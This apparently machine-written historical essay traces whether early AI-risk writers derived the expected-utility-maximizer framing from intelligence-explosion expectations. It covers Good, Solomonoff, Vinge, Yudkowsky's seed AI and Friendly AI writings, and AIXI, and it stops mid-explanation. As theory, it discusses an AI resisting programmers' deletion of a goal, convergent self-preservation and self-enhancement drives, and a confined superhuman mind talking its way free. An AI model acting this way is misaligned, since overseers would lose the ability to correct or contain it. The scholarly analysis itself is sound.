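# Whether maximizer framings and intelligence-explosion expectations were derived from each other

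## The two beliefs, and what it would mean for one to come from the other

AI safety research studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Two beliefs run through much of the field's early writing. The first is that an advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximizer, an idealized chooser that economists and philosophers use as a model of rational decision. The second is that an AI that can improve itself will quickly become far more intelligent than humans. The statistician I. J. Good named this an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

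The two beliefs often appear in the same texts, so they can look like parts of one theory, and they may be. An author could have inferred an intelligence explosion from the maximizer framing, inferred the maximizer framing from an expected explosion, or held both beliefs for unrelated reasons. The answer bears on why so much AI safety work treated the danger as a problem about one powerful AI and its goals, with other AI systems and human institutions in the background. Each belief seems a possible explanation of this single-system focus.

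### Expected utility

Expected utility theory deals with choices whose results are uncertain. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent prefers it. To score an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and add up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

Here $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given act $A$, and $U(o)$ is its utility.

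The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome worth 5 whatever the weather. Without it, the walker either gets wet (0) or stays dry with nothing to carry (10). Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

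The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes rank the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. A utility function therefore determines both how the agent ranks outcomes and how much risk it will take for a better one.

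An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the act with the highest expected score on one fixed utility function. It does not have to calculate the scores, as long as it makes the same choices it would make if it did. The theory does not restrict what the function is about, so a maximizer could care about chess games, money or other people's welfare.

Economists and philosophers use the theory in two ways, as advice on how people ought to choose and as a prediction of how they do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the predictions fail in many real situations. The belief about AI is also a prediction. The theory's failures with people don't refute that belief, but they do mean that its defenders need to explain why machines would fit the theory better than people do.

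A much weaker idea, that of a goal-seeking system, often appears in the same texts. Such a system tends to act to bring about some result, whether or not its preferences fit a utility function. Every maximizer with a goal out in the world is goal-seeking, but many goal-seeking systems, including people, are not maximizers.

### Coherence arguments

Coherence arguments are meant to explain why anything would come to behave like a maximizer. They start from the claim that an agent will, in some situation, give up resources for nothing if it doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer.

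The simplest case involves circular preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with an academic in 1955 and three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank outweighs a small loss of pay. The academic also prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh rank. The dean, who has already offered A, takes a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original offer again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

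A defender of the argument takes a supposed rule of rational preference, such as "no circles", and looks for a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent who breaks the rule pays for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational.

That condition causes trouble for the dean, because an academic with foresight sees that accepting B leads to paying for A again, and so stops at C. Gustafsson repairs the argument by rearranging the offers. The dean first offers to end the matter if the academic pays a small fee to keep A. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the academic refuses B, the dean will offer C. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. They would therefore accept B at the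 previous step, because they prefer B to C. Refusing the fee thus means ending up with B, and since the academic prefers A minus a small fee to B, they knowingly pay to keep what they already had.

Ruling out circles does not yet give expected utility. For that, a defender has to argue for each of the axioms that together entail it:

- completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects
- transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z
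- independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged
- continuity: roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed

Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for the first three, but only something close to a money pump for continuity. Other philosophers are less convinced that the theory captures all rational preference. The encyclopedia's companion article, *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), lists four standing challenges: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

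Even a flawless coherence argument would show only that an agent with circular preferences could lose money to someone who offered it the right series of trades. It would not show that anyone will offer those trades, or that the agent will change as a result. Forecasting that AI will become coherent also requires a reason to expect that something will remove the exploitable preferences. Designers might do this, or competitors, or the system itself as it edits its own code. The last possibility connects maximizers to the intelligence explosion through convergence to rationality, the claim that a system which keeps improving itself comes to act like an expected utility maximizer.

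### The intelligence explosion and three claims inside it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to far above human intelligence, produced by machines that design better machines. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains in ability help produce further gains. The term covers more than a program rewriting its own code; *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also counts an AI that builds an entirely new system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, and includes improvement through training data and through many AI systems dividing up the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can also run through a research organization of people, AI agents and computers.

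People who discuss "self-improving AI" usually combine three claims: that a system can improve itself, that it wants to, and that the gains come fast and in one place.

On the question of ability, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identifies the crucial assumption as a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% (Chalmers' own example of diminishing returns), capability levels off at about 21% above where it started. Machines can improve themselves in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states a similar condition in terms of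 research: self-improvement has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds the growth assumptions scientifically implausible.

A system that can improve itself may not want to. Chalmers separates having a capacity from using it, and he thinks the most likely obstacles to an explosion are motivational. Humans might choose not to build such machines. The machines might also not want to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they work out that successors would not serve their interests. Salib (2024) argues for this reluctance in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He adds that "want" can be a metaphor throughout, since his argument only requires the system to act as if it had the desire.

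The usual reason for expecting the opposite is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as resources or survival. Greater intelligence is a likely example, because better decisions serve almost any goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists "cognitive enhancement" among the convergent values proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also lists exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. A more specific claim, called the self-improvement drive, is that a goal-seeking system will try to improve itself unless something counteracts this.

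An intelligence explosion might not need any such drive. If a company orders its AI systems to do AI research and they are good at it, the motive is the company's. An author can therefore believe in one without having a view about machines' goals.

How fast an intelligence explosion would happen and where it would happen are further, separate questions. Chalmers allows decades for the step from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as partly summarized in *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, devoted a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to local versus distributed explosions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and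 Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as each round of AI development going faster than the last, resulting in exponential growth, and does not specify where this happens.

A fast local takeoff is an intelligence explosion that takes days to months and happens inside one project or system.

### Three senses of "derived"

With the beliefs taken apart like this, the claim that one "came from" the other could mean quite different things.

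Saying that one belief came from the other could mean that one served as a premise for the other. We can test whether the premise was needed by removing it and seeing if the argument still holds. For example, a text might argue that an AI will maximize expected utility, that more intelligence raises expected utility for nearly any goal, and that the AI will therefore try to improve itself. The maximizer is a premise here, but most of the argument still holds if the AI merely pursues goals, so the author argued from the maximizer without needing it.

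Saying that one belief came from the other could instead be a claim about someone's intellectual history. A writer might become convinced that an intelligence explosion will happen, spend years wondering what the resulting machine would do, and take up decision theory to answer that question. Belief in the explosion would then have led the writer to the maximizer framing, even if no published argument derives the framing from that belief. The evidence for this kind of claim is dates, drafts and recollections, and the logic of the finished text is a poor guide.

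Both beliefs could also rest on a third idea, plausibly that intelligence is a general ability to reach goals. Someone who holds this idea may conclude that a more intelligent machine comes closer to the ideal chooser, and also that it will be better at designing machines. Neither conclusion supports the other, but the same people would tend to hold both. The explosion argument doesn't require a general notion of intelligence, though. Chalmers shows that it can be made with a narrower capacity, such as programming ability, provided that gains in that capacity lead to further gains.

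It is also possible that neither belief was derived from the other. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) divides the subject into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis, each with its own supporting arguments, though it concedes that such a division can hide connections. An author who presents two theses side by side has not inferred one from the other, even if later readers remember it that way. What readers took from a text is evidence of its influence, and must be kept separate from what the text argues and which belief its author held first.

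### Four links to test

Two of the links run directly between the beliefs. One, *maximizer to self-improvement*, is the argument in the imagined text above that an agent scoring its options by expected utility will often find that becoming better at choosing scores well. If the argument works, it shows only that the agent would want to improve itself. Whether it could, how fast it would improve, and where the improvement would happen all need separate support.

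*Self-improvement to maximizer* is the claim that self-improving systems converge to rationality, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defended in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The claim requires an explanation of why a system that edits itself would remove preferences that are irrational according to coherence arguments, rather than merely become faster or better informed. Someone who accepts both links is reasoning in a loop, since maximizers improve themselves and self-improvers become maximizers. That isn't fallacious, but the author has to start somewhere, and it matters whether the starting point is a full maximizer or just a goal-seeking system.

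The other two links run from a belief to the field's habits. *Maximizer to single-system focus* is the least explicit of the four. Expected utility theory describes one decision-maker facing "states", which cover everything relevant outside its control. These would include rival AI systems, governments and companies. A researcher who thinks in these terms could gradually come to treat those other actors as part of the background. But the mathematics doesn't require this, since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out their version of the theory in a 1944 book on games, where several players act at once.

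It is clearer how expecting a fast local takeoff could lead to a focus on a single system. If one project goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in days, nobody else has time to catch up or intervene, and the project's AI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* identifies rapid takeoff as Bostrom's major argument for expecting such an advantage. Speed alone would not be enough, since many systems could improve rapidly at the same time. Chalmers similarly argues that a single greater-than-human AI that values creating still greater ones may make an explosion inevitable if it comes first, but that if others precede it, they may be able to hold it in check.

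### Why the answer matters

Suppose researchers studied single systems because they expected a fast local takeoff. If they expected it partly because they thought a maximizer would drive its own improvement, then the maximizer framing indirectly contributed to that choice, and a critic who gives the framing little weight understates its role. Likewise, a critic who blames only the maximizer framing has to ask whether researchers believed in maximizers because they expected machines to keep rewriting themselves. And if a shared picture of intelligence produced both beliefs, neither is a satisfying explanation for the focus on single systems.

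The two beliefs can be cleanly separated only to the extent that people held one without the other. The most useful evidence therefore comes from writers who expected an intelligence explosion without having a maximizer in mind, or who worried about maximizers but expected slow progress spread over many laboratories. Where everyone in the record held both beliefs, we cannot tell from their shared habits which belief was responsible.

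The same issue determines what evidence should change researchers' minds about focusing on a single system. Gradual gains spread across competing companies are strong evidence against that focus if it rests on expecting a fast local takeoff. They matter much less if it rests on the maximizer framing, where the relevant evidence is about whether AI systems have stable, coherent preferences at all. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about how AI has developed and disagree about whether the focus is still justified.

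## 1965 to 1993: intelligence explosions without a maximizing machine

Good named the intelligence explosion in a few lines of a paper of more than fifty pages. Most of the paper is about how brains store and recall meaning, and how an artificial brain might do the same. The argument for the explosion is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest human.
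2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good's definition only guarantees that the machine designs better than people do. If people designed it, it is better at designing than its designers were, so it can presumably design something better than itself. This supports only one generation of improvement. Further generations require something like Chalmers' proportionality thesis, which Good doesn't argue for.

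None of the premises is about what the machine wants. But Good moves from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen, so something has to start the designing, and a motive could fill that role. His earlier writing shows that he had a human motive in mind, with the machine only having to comply. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described people educating the machine, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

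Good thought the machines' aims would affect the outcome of the explosion but not whether it happened. In the 1959 lecture he treats the explosion as certain once the machine is good enough. He says it could lead to Utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handle it, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving people. His 1965 proviso is that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Without docility, the machine might not be the last invention people *need* to make, but the explosion would still happen.

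### The machine that refuses

Good did consider a machine with wishes of its own. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. In the 1962 version, a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, but people could get around this by *permitting* it to improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

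Good was early in asking whether a machine would want to improve itself, but his answer is weaker than it looks. He removes one reason for refusing (the machine would no longer be building its own replacement) without giving a reason for agreeing. The word "permitting" suggests he assumed a selfish machine would welcome the chance, but he doesn't say why. It's also unclear that the machine in the story should feel reassured, since after changing out of all recognition it may not be the same machine in any sense it cares about.

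The story also shows that a maximizer would not necessarily improve itself. A machine that cared only about keeping its present job and form could be a perfect expected utility maximizer and still refuse every upgrade. To argue from maximizing to self-improvement, an author has to add a claim about which goals the machine is likely to have. Omohundro, who discussed Good's passage on the intelligence explosion in 2007 and 2008, tried to do this. Good treated refusal as a minor engineering difficulty.

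Good took a relaxed view of machine motivation in general. In 1962 he answered the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He said that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. A homing missile is a very simple goal-seeking system. Good used the example to defend the idea that machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and he didn't connect it to self-improvement.

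### What expected utility does in Good's paper

The 1965 paper does mention the principle of maximizing expected utility, in a section on communication. Good is discussing regeneration, his term for recovering a clean signal from a noisy one. Someone who hears a spoken word works out which word it was from a messy stretch of sound, then remembers the word and forgets most of the sound. A more cautious listener could keep several candidate words in mind, each with a probability, and use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. Good calls this probabilistic regeneration. It loses less information but leaves the listener more to process later.

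He says the ideal procedure is to work out the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, then take utilities into account when choosing which hypotheses to consider further or act on. He adds that the "principle of rationality" has been defined as the recommendation to maximize expected utility. But thinking takes effort, and a reasoner has to allow for that. A method that gives slightly worse guesses for much less work can be the better choice, which is why regeneration is useful.

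Good thinks meaning saves work in the same way. If people can express each proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stored every wording separately would need 10,000 links to connect two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. Good concludes that an ultraintelligent machine should also work with meanings, since it will be expensive enough without the extra links.

Good uses expected utility to decide how to build the machine economically, but it plays no part in his reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion. He also presents it as a recommendation, with an allowance for the effort of following it. He never predicts that the machine will have one fixed utility function and act on it.

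Good comes closer to such a prediction in one passage, where he says that people's probability estimates are not entirely rational, partly because the calculations are so hard, and suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might do better with the help of an ordinary computer. This resembles convergence to rationality, but the improvement comes from more computing power and doesn't require the machine to have modified itself. Good also describes an improvement only in the machine's probabilities and doesn't mention its preferences becoming more coherent. He refuses to guess what later generations would be like because ultraintelligent machines will design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

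Good knew decision theory, so ignorance of it is unlikely to explain all this. The 1965 passage cites his *Rational Decisions* (1952), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. *Rational Decisions* relates probability theory to the theory of rational behaviour and generalizes the statistician Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions. Good remained interested in the subject. A Mathematical Association of America review of a collection of his essays, first published in 1983, describes an opening part called "Bayesian Rationality" that discusses maximizing expected utility.

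We can't tell from the dates which idea came first. The earliest source Good gives for the intelligence explosion is a book review he published in 1951, the year of the lecture. His explosion argument only needs a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task, including design, and doesn't use his definition of reasoning as logic plus probability. He could still have got both ideas from a general view of intelligence, since a machine that reasons better by that definition is closer to the ideal decision-maker.

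Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, which a human instructor would teach much as one teaches a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. Each artificial synapse would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger when it contributed successfully, and a small chance of weakening when it went unused for a while. Such training might well produce a system that pursues goals, but Good gives no argument that the system would have the consistent preferences of an expected utility maximizer, and his argument for an intelligence explosion does not require them.

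### Solomonoff's growth equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff described the feedback mathematically, nearly thirty years before the growth equations that Yudkowsky and Bostrom discussed in 2013 and 2014. He had spent most of his career on inductive inference, which means getting machines to learn general patterns from data. He listed seven milestones, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting on AI and ending with a machine many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists.

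His model has two quantities that change over time. One is $c$, the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the community at the start set to 1. The other is $x$, the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Spending on AI computers is a constant, $R$:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

According to the first equation, the community grows by however many artificial researchers the budget buys. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff sets $A$ to $(\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.173, so that a community that stayed the same size would double computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give $R\,dx = A\,c\,dc$, and integrating from the starting values gives

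$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Once $c$ is large, the squared term dominates and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date. This takes 4.62 years if the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the entire original community at starting prices ($R = 1$). It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth, so cutting spending a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17 years.

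Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 corresponds to $R = 0.1$, which puts the infinity in about 2036. He didn't take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid, but he thought at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely.

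The model assumes that:

- artificial researchers can replace human ones
- twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, however hard the remaining problems are
- computing can keep getting cheaper without limit

Solomonoff singles out the last of these as critical. Past gains came from radically new technologies such as the transistor, and he admits that expecting more from undiscovered technologies rests only on faith based on past performance. The assumption about progress looks at least as doubtful, since new ideas may get harder to find.

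The equations have no term for what the machines want. If $R$ is zero, $c$ stays at 1 forever, because growth depends on people continuing to buy machines. The model assumes that the machines do the research people bought them for, so a general refusal would stop the growth, but it doesn't require them to want anything for themselves. It also doesn't require any machine to rewrite its own code. Solomonoff lists a machine that can usefully work on improving itself as one of his milestones and calls it a critical point, but the growth in his equations comes from cheaper hardware and more copies.

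He mentions goals only briefly, when discussing how society should use the machines. He wanted them to predict the results of social policies, and noticed that publishing a prediction can make it come true. If several predictions would each come true once published, the machine needs "ethical guidelines" for choosing among them, or a human has to choose.

### One machine or many

Neither Good nor Solomonoff assumed that the explosion would happen inside one system. Solomonoff's $c$ covers a whole research community, including its human members, and he planned to match the computer scientists by building ten thousand copies of one machine. In an afterthought to the paper, he came to favor larger machines. He argued that human scientists communicate through speech and writing, which carry little information, while the parts of a large machine could share everything in detail. He therefore expected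 a machine $n$ times as large to be much more than $n$ times as productive.

Good had made a similar point in 1962: machines would benefit from communicating so closely that they could act as one. Whether there was one machine or several would then be a matter of definition. He also thought it desirable to have only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

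Neither of these reasons for preferring one machine depends on expected utility or on one project racing ahead of everyone else. Good proposed merging two existing rival machines into one as a remedy for conflict, whereas later writing that focuses on a single system treats one powerful AI as the source of the danger.

### Vinge's four routes

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected the change to be much more sudden. He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could arrive in any of four ways: computers could "wake up"; large networks could wake up along with their users; people could become superhuman through very close links with computers; or biologists could improve the human brain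 directly.

Vinge expects a runaway from all four for the same reason. Minds better than ours will make faster progress, and that progress will include creating still better minds on a shorter time scale. He compares this to the step from natural selection to human thought, which can try things out in the head instead of in the world. Like Good's argument, this one is about ability. It applies to an enhanced human or a network of people as well as to an AI, so it can't depend on the goals of any particular kind of machine.

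In Vinge's account, competition between people drives the process. He argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. Competition also undermines built-in safety rules, because he thinks rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would choose the more dangerous version.

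Vinge quotes Good's explosion passage and criticizes him for not pursuing its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argues by analogy that confining the machine would fail. A person under house arrest, whose masters thought a million times more slowly, could surely come up with "helpful advice" over years of their own time that happened to set them free. This assumes that the machine would want to get out, and Vinge supports the assumption only by inviting the reader to imagine being in its place. He needs the assumption for his argument about confinement, which concerns a superhuman mind that already exists.

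He also separated speed from location, which the idea of a fast local takeoff combines. He allowed for a transformation within a month or two, or even a day or two, but with enough networked devices it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all the routes to a singularity through people working with machines, and that it might get there before anything else. That explosion would be fast but spread across the world, with millions of people taking part.

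The minds Vinge expected at the end of the process fit the picture of a single maximizer particularly badly. He thought strongly superhuman beings could copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. Such beings might still share one consistent set of preferences, but that would need an argument, which Vinge doesn't give.

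## 1996 to 2005: the first designs for machines that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vinge. In a mailing-list post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reading a sentence about a point where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He thought that Vinge was right and that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*.

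He announced the essay on 18 November 1996, in a post headed *Sites*. He described it there as an attempt to make clear how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and said it explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. Someone who believes this has little use for the maximizer framing, because the framing is meant to predict what a smarter machine would do.

The essay bases its argument for an explosion on computing speed, and Papworth quotes the opening in *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years of research. If AIs do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, and faster computers get through a subjective year sooner. After machines reach human level, the first doubling therefore takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years. (The quoted wording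 may be later than 1996, since Yudkowsky kept revising the essay. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* dates from May 2001.) As in Solomonoff's equations, the argument doesn't depend on what the machines want, as long as they do the research.

### Seed AI, and a goal system with no goals in it

Yudkowsky announced a design nearly two years later, in September 1998, when he posted a half-finished draft of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Its alternative titles included "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences" and "The Art of Seed AIs". When the Foresight Institute published news of version 2.0a in 2000, he explained that a seed AI is one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. Programmers build a modest first version, and the AI improves itself from there. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls self-improving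 software a dream of computer scientists since the field began.

Goals became part of the discussion because these machines would rewrite themselves. In December 1998 Billy Brown, another member of the mailing list, wrote that a seed AI's goal system had to work on a purely rational basis, because no group of humans could impose lasting artificial constraints on a self-modifying system that complex. Yudkowsky (1998) replied, "Hallelujah, I finally found someone sane!"

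"Purely rational" did not yet mean maximizing a fixed utility function. In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that posthumans would find their own goals, and that a formal goal system using probabilistic logic would produce goals whatever goals it started with. He claimed to have a formal result to this effect. In a 2008 essay, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled the argument as one in which we can always condition on the belief that life has meaning. In the language of expected utility, let $p$ be the probability that some goal really is worth pursuing. If no goal is, every act is worth zero, so the score of an act $A$ is

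$$p \cdot V(A) + (1-p)\cdot 0$$

The second term is the same for every act, so it drops out of the comparison. The machine should therefore act as if something matters and find out what it is. Yudkowsky called this the Interim Goal System. It uses the arithmetic of expected utility without specifying a utility function, and it includes no method for discovering what $V$ is.

Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that differed only in their goals. His own had the Interim Goal System. The other, which he named "Bostrom's AI", started with one permanent goal, to maximize joy, and never had to justify it. So in early 1999, more than two years after he started promoting the Singularity, he treated a machine that maximizes a fixed quantity as somebody else's design.

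The dates show fairly clearly that he expected an intelligence explosion first, and turned to goal systems while working out how to build the machine that would cause it. But public posts only show when he announced an idea, and he may have thought about goals privately before 1998.

### The goal system of 2001

In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote two long documents for the Singularity Institute, which had been founded the year before. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* set out his theory of how an AI would think. In the cognitive architecture it describes, code implements senses, the AI abstracts concepts from sensory experience, and it builds thoughts out of those concepts. He gave his account of goals in the companion volume, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), where he asked how to build a seed AI that stays benevolent, or "Friendly".

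His goal system has *supergoals*, which the AI values for their own sake, and *subgoals*, which it values only because it predicts they will lead to supergoals. A subgoal therefore loses its value when the reason for it goes away. In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's good consequences then loses value and A's desirability drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the value of E falls to 8.35.

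This is close to expected utility theory. Yudkowsky says that with enough computing power an AI could do without subgoals and judge each possible action by how much supergoal fulfillment it expects the action to produce. He thought the AI should regard its goal system as an approximation to this ideal. If "supergoal fulfillment" is read as "utility", the ideal is an expected utility maximizer.

The difference is that Yudkowsky did not want the supergoals to be fixed. He imagines an AI that is certain of three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and programmers who want to delete G3. The AI stops them, because otherwise its future self would work toward only two of the three things it currently values. To avoid this, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its supergoals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and the programmers' statements as evidence.

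Suppose the AI is 90% sure that some action X is Friendly. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers have a 90% chance of objecting if X is unFriendly and a 0.01% chance of objecting by mistake if it is Friendly. If they object, the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. If a Friendly act is worth 1 and an unFriendly one −1 (values added here for illustration), X's expected value falls from 0.8 to about −1.0. The AI then drops X without treating the objection as tampering with its goals.

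One could still describe such an AI with a fixed utility function, provided the function covers both what happens in the world and what "Friendliness" truly refers to. The AI would be uncertain about both. But Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be able to correct the structure of its goal system as well as the content, treating even its own code as evidence of what its programmers thought was a good idea. If someone later wrote a better book with a completely different philosophy, the AI should redesign itself to match. He admitted that this is circular, since the goal system has to evaluate itself. It is hard to name any function that an AI like this would have been maximizing all along.

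### How rewriting and goals depend on each other in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* contains early versions of both direct links between the two beliefs. In one direction, Yudkowsky argued that self-rewriting puts strict demands on a goal system. If someone replaced an AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one and deleted its memory of the fast one, the AI would eventually notice the problem and reinvent the fast one. The same process would remove any safety rule that the AI saw no reason to keep. Programmers therefore have to make each desired behavior follow from a seed AI's supergoals, as something the AI would have invented for itself, rather than add constraints separately.

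That is advice to designers, not a claim that self-modifying machines converge to rationality. Yudkowsky does predict that a mature seed AI will clean up inconsistencies left by its programmers, but it would do so using a goal system that is already mostly coherent. He also considers a machine without such a system, which picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. He expects its actions to cancel each other out, and says that in a self-modifying AI this would quickly tear the mind apart. He gives no reason to think an incoherent machine would turn itself into a maximizer.

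In the other direction, Yudkowsky lists self-enhancement as a "convergent subgoal", an early term for what is now called instrumental convergence. A typical goal system favors a future containing an effective agent with the same goals, and the simplest way to get one is to become more effective. Omohundro's paper described the same self-improvement drive seven years later. The argument requires only a goal that benefits from continued attention. Yudkowsky notes that an AI with a goal it can finish once and for all has no use for its own existence afterwards, and that an AI that wants to shut itself down will not try to survive.

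He bases his expectation of a fast takeoff on recursive self-enhancement, the option of adding hardware, and the speed of transistors compared with neurons, not on either link. The AI improves itself because people designed it to. He warned programmers against making self-improvement a supergoal; a Friendly AI should want to improve itself because it can do more good if it is smarter.

The focus on one system, however, does come from the takeoff. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology as fast as physics allows, potentially giving it almost absolute physical power. He called this the most likely outcome, as well as the safest one to plan for. He listed many diverse AIs among the harder cases that a careful designer should also prepare for, because one unFriendly AI among millions could do severe damage.

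By 2004 he had moved closer to the idea of a machine with a fixed target. He now thought "really powerful optimization process" was a more accurate term than "artificial intelligence", and his list of technical problems for Friendly AI included keeping a well-specified abstract invariant intact in a self-modifying goal system.

### AIXI: a maximizer that does not rewrite itself

While Yudkowsky was describing architectures in prose, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, in one equation. He introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed it in a 2005 book. AIXI combines decision theory with Solomonoff's method of inductive inference, and Hutter argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

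AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. It wants as much total reward as possible by the final cycle, $m$. It chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,M(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

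The formula is easiest to read from the right. $M$ is a universal computer and each $q$ is a program that might be running the environment. AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far, and gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The weights determine the probability AIXI assigns to each possible future. It adds up the rewards in each future and works backwards from cycle $m$, averaging over what the environment might do and taking the maximum over its own actions. Then it performs the first action of the best plan.

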